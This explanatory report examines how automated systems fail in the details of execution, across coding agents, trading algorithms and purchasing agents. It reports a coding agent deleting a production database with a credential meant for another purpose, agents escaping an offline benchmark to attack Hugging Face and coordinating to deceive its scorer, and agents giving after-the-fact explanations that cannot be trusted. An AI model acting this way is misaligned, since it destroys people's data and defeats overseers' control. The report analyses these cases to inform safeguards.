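Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Agents' changes were also less likely than people's to contain a security warning sign, such as a password in the code (2.9% against 4.6%), although Claude Code's rate was 9.5%. The agents' code did not need more follow-up work per changed line than people's code did. These results give little evidence that merged agent code is plainly worse than human code.

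The comparison is loose, though. Kraishan sensibly took the human changes from 810 repositories where agents were also active. But the revert figures cover 17,756 changes by Codex alone, and all five agents together opened only 9,750 in those repositories. Many of the Codex changes must therefore come from other projects, and differences between projects may explain part of Codex's advantage. Users also choose which tasks to give each agent, and may give agents the more clearly specified ones.

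Counting reverts also misses hidden faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it. Review records exist for about 5% of Codex's changes and 51% of Copilot's. If people look at Codex's code less, they may find less to undo. Kraishan took the file that each pull request altered most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of a revert. That search misses faults that someone fixed without mentioning a revert, and it could count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file.

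The scan for warning signs is especially prone to missing left-out safeguards, because it searched for dangerous patterns only in the lines that each change added. Those lines don't include a missing check, or an old dangerous call that the agent should have replaced. These are the most common failures that Bai and colleagues found, so agents could do well on Kraishan's measure and still regularly leave out safeguards. The scan would also miss safeguards that people left out.

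### How much the volume of code explains

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) compared projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by the same five agents, using SonarQube, a program that checks code for faults and poor structure. Of these fixes, 190 (16%) introduced at least one new issue.

These fixes introduced 1,190 issues, of which 1,059 were code smells. A code smell is a weakness that makes code harder to maintain, such as the same text repeated in many places or a function that is too complicated to follow easily. SonarQube reported only 48 bugs, but rated 41 of them at its highest severity. The most common bug was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash the program when that line runs.

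Cynthia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between agents in the number of issues per line changed, although Cursor's typical rate was somewhat higher. The raw counts differ much more, with 331 issues in Cursor's 40 fixes and 99 in Devin's 100, but a single Cursor fix contained 233 of them. Claude Code had issues in 8 of its 15 fixes, but 15 fixes are far too few to rank it. The study includes no human code, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer issues.

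Size also complicates Kraishan's results. Claude Code's changes have a high rate of security warning signs, but they are typically more than nine times as long as people's, and the difference per line is negligible. When Kraishan grouped changes by size, agents and people had similar densities of warning signs in every group except the largest, where the agents' density was slightly lower.

A reviewer who counts faulty pull requests will find more from whichever agent writes the longest ones. Counting faults per thousand lines is fairer, and a team can also set a hard limit on how much an agent may change at once. That limit also helps with harm by accumulation. One repeated string does no damage, but several hundred across a project make every later change slower and riskier. It is uncertain whether agents cause this buildup, since Kraishan found no extra follow-up work within 90 days, but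 that is a short time for such a problem to appear.

Both studies describe agents from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier. They also share a source, so any agreement between them about size is not independent confirmation.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026 its founder described what an AI agent had done the previous afternoon. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, names the agent as Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report, adds the response of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The sequence was as follows:

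1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system in which developers try things out.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. Instead of stopping, it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
4. Deletion required an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands. The agent found one in an unrelated location. According to Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created this token only to add and remove custom web domains.
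5. The token in fact carried full permissions. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete command, and Railway's system executed the command without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database, the live data on which customers depended. In about nine seconds the database was gone, along with the backups attached to the volume.

PocketOS lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and it restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane.

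What happened is fairly well established, because Railway confirmed the token's permissions and acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into its system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. The agent's reasons are much less certain. Crane quoted the agent's later explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model can explain its earlier actions convincingly whether or not the explanation is true, so the quotation is weak evidence about the cause.

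The agent exceeded its authority when it used a credential meant for another purpose, and it could do so much harm because limits were missing. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Nothing enforced that rule, but a token that could change only domains would have stopped the deletion, and a delay would have given people time to cancel it. Railway has since added the delay to the old route and to the deletion of backups.

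Reading the plan more closely would not have helped much. The agent chose to delete the volume only after it met an unexpected error, so a plan for a routine staging task would not have mentioned the deletion. Requiring approval for each command might have prevented it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, reproduces the command, which contains the word "volumeDelete" and identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits. Nothing in it shows that the volume held live data. A careful person would have stopped at "delete", but someone who believed the agent was tidying up staging might well have approved it.

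### Similar incidents

PocketOS is probably not an isolated case. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that coding agents "keep wiping production databases". The post is from the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, and it promotes a version of them that has no reset command and verifies every step of a migration (a change to a database's structure). Removing the reset command is firmer protection than a written rule, because an agent can't run a command that doesn't exist. But Prisma has a reason to make the accidents sound common, so the post is weak evidence of how often they happen.

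Faisal reports a larger incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The agents exceeded their authority on a scale that no one reviewing individual actions could have followed, and their sharing of methods resembles the spread that Vaid later measured.

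We can't estimate from this evidence how likely an agent is to delete a database. Dramatic cases attract attention (Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days), while a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to publicise its mistake. The agent at PocketOS ran on Opus 4.6, which also produced many unverified fixes in *AgentLens*, but one incident isn't enough to establish a connection. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many agents held similar credentials and met similar errors without doing harm, which the incident reports don't include.

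## What went wrong in automated trading

Trading failures are better documented than most accidents with coding agents because regulators can demand a firm's orders, emails and system logs, and often publish what they find. Trading firms have also let software choose execution details for more than twenty years. The flash crash of 2010 and the failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show what can happen when those choices have no effective limit. None of these cases involved an AI agent. The programs followed fixed rules, and people made the first mistakes or chose the settings. The cases are therefore evidence about speed, limits and the timing of checks, but not about a language model's judgment.

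### How one order becomes thousands

An investor who sends a very large sell order all at once uses up the buyers near the current price and has to accept worse prices for the rest. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms, programs that split an order into many small ones and spread them over time. Gensler (2010) described the procedure in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* while head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. The investor picks an algorithm from a drop-down menu on the broker's system and sets a few values, such as the trading period and the order's maximum share of market volume. The investor then clicks "OK", and the algorithm starts sending orders.

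Traders call the original instruction the parent order and the pieces child orders. One common way to slice an order uses the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. The algorithm looks up how much of a stock usually trades at each time of day and sends larger child orders at the busier times.

A person approves the parent order. The size, timing and often the price of each child order are execution details, which nobody reads before the order goes out.

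### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A software fault on 1 August 2012 cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the causes back nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched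 it on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate only the new code. But the technician who copied the code to the router's eight servers missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

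The programme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server sent child orders for each flagged customer order and continued after the order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were filled but never passed this information to the router. The router kept trading while staff searched for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

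In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. On average:

4,000,000 executions ÷ 212 orders ≈ 19,000 executions per order

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

The second figure spreads the final loss evenly over the 45 minutes, although the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could later sell the shares.

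People could not have reviewed every execution as it happened. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than five working years to read them all. Reading the 212 customer orders would have been quick, but it would not have revealed the fault, because there was nothing wrong with the orders. A sample audit the next day would easily have found the fault, but Knight had already lost the money by then.

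A check would have been more useful earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Failing that, an automatic check could have compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered, but Knight had no such check. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together, so at the average rate the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

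Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened. They could not quickly tell what was happening because the account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had warnings, a limit and people watching, but none of these automatically stopped the orders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

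On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent within three minutes and were back near $40 a minute later.

The joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, begins its account with one large sell order. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect shares it already owned against a fall. The algorithm aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading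 volume, with no limit on price or time.

Investors often cap their share of the volume in this way because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. Gensler testified that volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the recent average for that half hour. The fund's order took about 21 minutes. At a tenth of the volume, it would have taken about three and a half hours under the same 9% rule.

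By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. Aldrich and colleagues point out that a fault in trade reporting began and ended at nearly the same times as the crash, so the pause may not have been the only reason for the recovery.

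People still dispute how much the fund's order mattered. In a statement reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME, the company that runs the exchange, called the order a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the head of Nanex, a market data company, considers the order a red herring. Nanex argues that the fund never sent orders priced to sell immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, however, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best available price at once.

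The 1.3% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the day's volume came from traders who held contracts only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the intermediaries they identified never exceeded 6,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. The fund was selling 75,000, so other buyers had to take most of them. This finding isn't independent support for the joint report, because the report drew on an early version of their work and all four of them had worked for the CFTC. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) answered another objection, that the fund's individual sales did not line up with the falls in price. Berman argued that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this took several minutes to spread.

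In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to fill. Aldrich and colleagues examined the complete list of E-mini orders and concluded that his were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the joint report's explanation, in which a large and badly executed order entered an already unsettled market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, emphasise a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices on different markets in line. We can't know what would have happened without the fund's order, so we can't say exactly how much it contributed. It probably mattered a good deal, but mainly because of the state the market was already in.

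We can learn from the order's settings even if the order didn't cause the crash. They looked ordinary at 2:32, and a careful reviewer might well have approved them. The danger depended on what the market did next, so a check on this kind of order has to run throughout the trade. It also has to cover the price, because the algorithm was designed to keep its pace within the limit. For example, the algorithm could have paused whenever the price fell 2% below its starting level.

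The fund was selling to protect itself against falling prices, so a limit that stops the program when prices fall would remove that protection when it is most valuable. Pausing to ask a person seems better here than cancelling the order or letting it run.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool traders could use to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

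The trader made the first mistake, then checked the basket's value, but a software fault made that check misleading. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the field the trader checked should have multiplied the units by the previous day's index price. Because the price feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute", although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

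A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss without reading them, and the trader dismissed them all. One soft block had a $100 million threshold for the total value of a basket. Without the price feed, it could not calculate the total, so the warning at the bottom of the list was only that the value could not be found.

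The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a second pop-up, which showed a total of about $196 billion for the orders that remained. The trader clicked "OK". The two notices together account for the money as follows:

| Stage | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Hard blocks stopped part of the basket | $248 billion |
| Arrival in the trading system | Controls blocked seven orders | $7 billion |
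| During trading | Controls suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
| On the exchanges | The algorithm sold shares | $1.4 billion |
| After 14 minutes | The trader cancelled what was left | about $25 billion |

An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

Unlike in the flash crash, the whole error was made before trading began. A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped it, and Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. London's hard limit was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could in principle reach $698 billion. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just below that would still total about $87 billion.

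The basket warning also shows that people need to decide in advance what a check does when its data are missing. Because the price was missing, the check only added a warning to a long list. Blocking the order until someone could calculate its value would have been inconvenient but much safer.

The algorithm was spreading the order over the rest of the day using VWAP (volume-weighted average price), so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled. This pace probably saved Citigroup more money than its monitoring staff did. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them. A second team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, emailed 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader had already found the error while checking a colleague's work.

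Limits can also weaken over time. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the stock's price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a maximum-size setting 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

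An AI agent could make the same first mistake, since putting a number in the wrong field is much like giving cents to a refund tool that expects dollars. It could read all 711 warnings without tiring, while people tend to stop reading alerts when they see too many. But an agent allowed to dismiss warnings might treat them as obstacles, as the PocketOS agent apparently treated its credential error. A hard block works equally well against mistakes by people and by agents.

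### Limits before an order leaves the firm

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges, and their controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop three kinds of order before it gets there:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders outside suitable limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period
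- orders that appear to be duplicates

Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule lets each firm set its own limits.

The SEC's market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's order router failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data, and had responded by fixing that particular problem. The case against Knight was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), and ended with a $12 million penalty.

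The EU sets its requirements in a directive, MiFID II, and a more detailed regulation, RTS 6. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guide by the law firm CMS, lists the limits a firm must apply before sending an order. They include price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price, and maximum values and volumes for each order. Firms must also cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. To guard against the kind of fault Knight had, they must limit how often a strategy can repeat itself.

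Limits on the size of single orders can miss a large trade, because an algorithm splits it into small "child" orders. The fund's child orders in the flash crash could all have passed such a limit. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance on supervising algorithmic trading. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that ESMA expects cumulative checks, so that splitting an order does not get it past the limits. CMS adds that hard blocks are mandatory while soft blocks are only recommended. The guidance is not binding, but it shows firms what supervisors will look for.

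### AI agents that trade

MiFID II and RTS 6 don't mention AI, but Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their yearly self-assessments. Linklaters' *MiFID II* adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects trading decisions. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software determines any single parameter of an order, even when people take part, with exceptions for routing and for processing after the trade. On that reading, the rules would still apply if an investment firm's employee approved an AI agent's trades but the agent had chosen the quantity.

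Ordinary investors in the United States can already trade through AI agents, though regulators have said little about them. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect agents from other companies to a dedicated account. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, and that the agents can trade without a person approving each transaction. Robinhood (2026) says in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the orders the agents place.

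On 23 June, two members of Congress led a letter asking the SEC about brokers' responsibilities and the risks to investors and markets (Foster and Sherman, 2026). *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the letter's deadline, though it is a weak source because the blog is anonymous. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) reports that the SEC and the CFTC are working on frameworks for governing AI.

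As the SEC describes it, the market access rule applies whether a person or a program wrote the order, so a broker that sends agents' orders to an exchange should still need limits on price, size and total exposure. Those limits mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent that made a thousand small, foolish trades could stay within all of them and still lose most of the customer's money. The customer's most dependable hard limit is the amount they put into the agent's account, provided the agent can't borrow or add to it.

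## What goes wrong in automated purchasing and contract review

After a company approves a purchasing budget, or a policy such as "keep the warehouse stocked at a reasonable cost", someone still has to choose the supplier, quantity, price and terms of each purchase, such as the delivery date and who pays for returns. When the goods arrive, someone also has to compare the order, the delivery and the invoice, because a supplier can bill for 100 boxes and send 70. If an AI agent does the buying, all of these are execution details.

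There is less public evidence on purchasing agents than on code or trading. Companies rarely publish whom they paid or how much, and no regulator demands the records of an overpriced order the way the SEC demanded Knight Capital's. The available evidence is mostly simulations, a few small shops that AI companies ran as experiments, some anecdotes, and one well-documented government case in which the software reviewed contracts but did not make purchases.

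### What to buy and how much

In November 2026 an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs he had not asked for. He had given his AI agent a photo of his shopping list, and the agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in an online cart. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, quotes their exchange afterwards. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent said it had added them for no reason. As with the PocketOS agent, an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence about the cause.

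Smith checked out the cart himself, so he could have seen every item and quantity before paying. This is one man's account of a harmless mistake, but it shows that a last look before payment doesn't always catch what the plan left open. Software that flagged the cart items not on his list would probably have helped him more than a longer look.

In April 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge. The agent had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run the café profitably and work out the operational details itself. Its orders included 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Associated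 Press reporting. By mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, though Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained much of the gap.

An Andon Labs employee suspected that the agent stopped taking old orders into account once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If so, each order may have looked sensible by itself, and a person reading one order at a time might have agreed. A running count of gloves already bought would have been more useful to that person than the individual orders.

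An earlier Andon Labs experiment gave its agent a weak limit on quantity. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that an agent ran in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent's instructions stated that the shop could store about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this". This was a request rather than a hard limit, and it left the agent to decide how far above 30 was excessive.

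### Fraudulent suppliers and short deliveries

Choosing a supplier is riskier when some suppliers cheat. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated online retail business for a year, five times. The agent started with 100,000 yuan, could run up to four shops at once, and bought stock by bargaining with suppliers in a chat. Fixed rules set the suppliers' prices and concessions, and a language model only put the suppliers' decisions into words, so every model faced the same market.

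Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some cheated before the deal, with inflated prices behind a false deadline, a discount that never came or a membership fee. Others quoted ordinary prices, then delivered defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the quantity ordered. The table shows five of the 18 models.

| Model | Average final assets (yuan) | Share of order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Average amount (yuan) |
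|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 18.48% | 689,000 |
| Fable 5 | 805,000 | 3.46% | 50,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 6.13% | 58,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0.12% | 400 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 20.11% | 13,000 |

These amounts are what the agents paid, which is more than they lost, because even a cheating supplier usually delivered most of the goods. The shares also varied a lot between runs. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so small differences in rank mean little. (Alibaba's Qwen team built the benchmark and included its own models, though none of them came first on either measure.)

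GPT-5.6 Sol, the most profitable agent, also sent the most money to fraudulent suppliers. An owner who looked only at the year's profit would have had no reason to check its suppliers.

Every model, including the careful ones, contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to their share of all suppliers. But Claude Opus 4.7 went on to buy from only 4% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 32%. Most agreements with fraudulent suppliers (943 of 1,141) were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice.

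In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at 112 yuan each, and six days later it received a notice that 103 had arrived. No message showed both numbers, and the agent never compared them, so it missed that it had paid 5,264 yuan for 47 packs that did not come. Software could have caught the shortfall by subtracting the quantity delivered from the quantity ordered.

In the same run, the agent did check a phone supplier before ordering again. It found no returns, praised the phones' "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at a higher price. But only four of the first 12 had sold, and returns took three to seven days to arrive. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the units sold from that lot. The check was accurate but too early to be useful. A rule against placing a second order with any supplier until the return period had passed would have been slower but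 safer.

### Price and terms

An agent can also find an honest supplier and agree to a bad deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the basic version, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity, q, and a total payment, T, for up to ten rounds:

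seller's profit = T − 30q

buyer's expected profit = 60 × (expected number sold) − T

The buyer's calculation is harder. Suppose the buyer orders 40 units and demand is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. When demand is weak, some units go unsold, and when it is strong, the buyer runs out. On average the buyer sells only about 36 units, which brings in $2,160 instead of the $2,400 from selling all 40. A buyer who agrees to pay $2,300, expecting to make $100, will lose $140 on average.

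Liang and Xu told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The three weakest models agreed to a contract that lost one side money in 19.2% of cases, the middle three in 0.6%, and the three strongest never did. In 109 of the 138 bad contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of them.

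Current models will therefore seldom make this mistake when someone gives them all the figures they need. A working purchasing agent has to find its costs and estimate demand first, and correct arithmetic on a wrong cost still produces a bad contract. A profitable contract can also be a poor deal. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the combined profit as a seller and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Almost all of those deals would have passed a check for losses.

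In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stocked and priced a shop for about a month. Anthropic employees began requesting tungsten cubes, and the agent quoted prices without researching its costs. It then bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the experiment and measured it themselves. The customers were Anthropic staff who enjoyed tricking the agent, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, so we can learn little about real suppliers from the results.

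Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the required research was among the most effective changes, but it made several at once, so nobody can tell how much human approval contributed.

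Anthropic also added a second agent, running on the same model, as a manager. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it, as discounts had.

Terms can be wrong even when the price and quantity are modest. One employee asked to fix a price in advance for onions in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Someone who knew the law had to catch the problem, because a $260 deal would have passed almost any limit on price or size.

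Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that they talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. The reporters were trying to get free things, so the episode shows what determined customers can do but doesn't indicate how often ordinary customers would do the same.

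Much larger deployments exist, but they have fewer published results. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, citing Pactum's own website. They measured nothing at Walmart, so the example is evidence that companies trust agents with this work, but not that the agents get good terms.

### Overpayments too small to question

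Suppose a company buys 400 different items once a month, each at a fair price of $400, which comes to $1.92 million a year. It approves a budget of $2 million and has a person review any order that costs over 5% more than the last order for the same item. One agent always pays 3% more than the fair price. Another pays 3% more each month than it paid the month before. (These numbers are invented.)

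| How the agent overpays | Price in month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% above the fair price | $412 | $412 | $412 | $57,600 |
| 3% above the previous order | $412 | $478 | $570 | about $419,000 |

Nobody reviews any orders from either agent. Anyone who checked one of the first agent's orders would find a difference of $12, which is probably less than it costs to ask about it. The first agent even ends the year under budget. The second agent would not hit a $2 million spending cap until the eleventh month, after overpaying by about $289,000.

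The 5% rule misses the second agent because the rule compares each price with one that is already too high. Comparing it with an outside price, such as a fresh quote from another supplier, would expose the problem in the second month, when the agent pays 6.1% above the fair price. The first agent would still pass. To catch it, somebody has to add up the differences across many orders, or estimate the total from a sample that gives more weight to expensive orders.

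Something like the second agent's drift may happen in practice. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers. They compared each price with the best one the agent had already obtained for that item, then shuffled the order of the agent's prices to see what chance would produce. For 16 of the 18 models, the actual sequence was worse than the shuffled ones, which suggests that the agents were giving up discounts they had already obtained.

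### The Veterans Affairs contract list

In the best-documented government case, a script rather than an AI agent reviewed purchases that people had already made. In February 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, counted 76,000 contracts, so staff would have had to read more than 2,500 a day.

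The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, was picking out VA contracts to cancel before it had an AI tool. ProPublica reports that employees in that period sometimes had little time to defend a contract, in one case just a few hours. An internal email from the same period also limited each justification to 255 characters. Staff were under pressure, but these limits predate the tool and aren't evidence of how staff later reviewed the AI's list.

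Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE on 17 March and finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool ran older OpenAI models in two passes. The first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and the second decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Both passes covered only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words.

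The central instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica's separate analysis of the instructions shows how much they left to the model. The instructions did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain which consultants were necessary, and they gave the model no way to judge whether a price was reasonable. They did list work that VA staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that staff could do the work. The only clarifications that addressed past errors were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

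The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was too far removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had recorded every detail of that contract as "not found", but flagged it anyway because nothing showed that it involved clinical support. Missing data did not stop the order in Citigroup's system either.

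The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it took an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were available in a public database. One $34 million contract looks plausible, but 1,100 of them total more than $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure over a thousand times.

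The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts above the others. He maintains that no contract ended without human review and that staff later corrected the wrong values. A VA spokesman described multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, but many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. The public figures don't include how many flagged contracts the reviewers kept, so outsiders cannot estimate what share of the tool's errors they caught.

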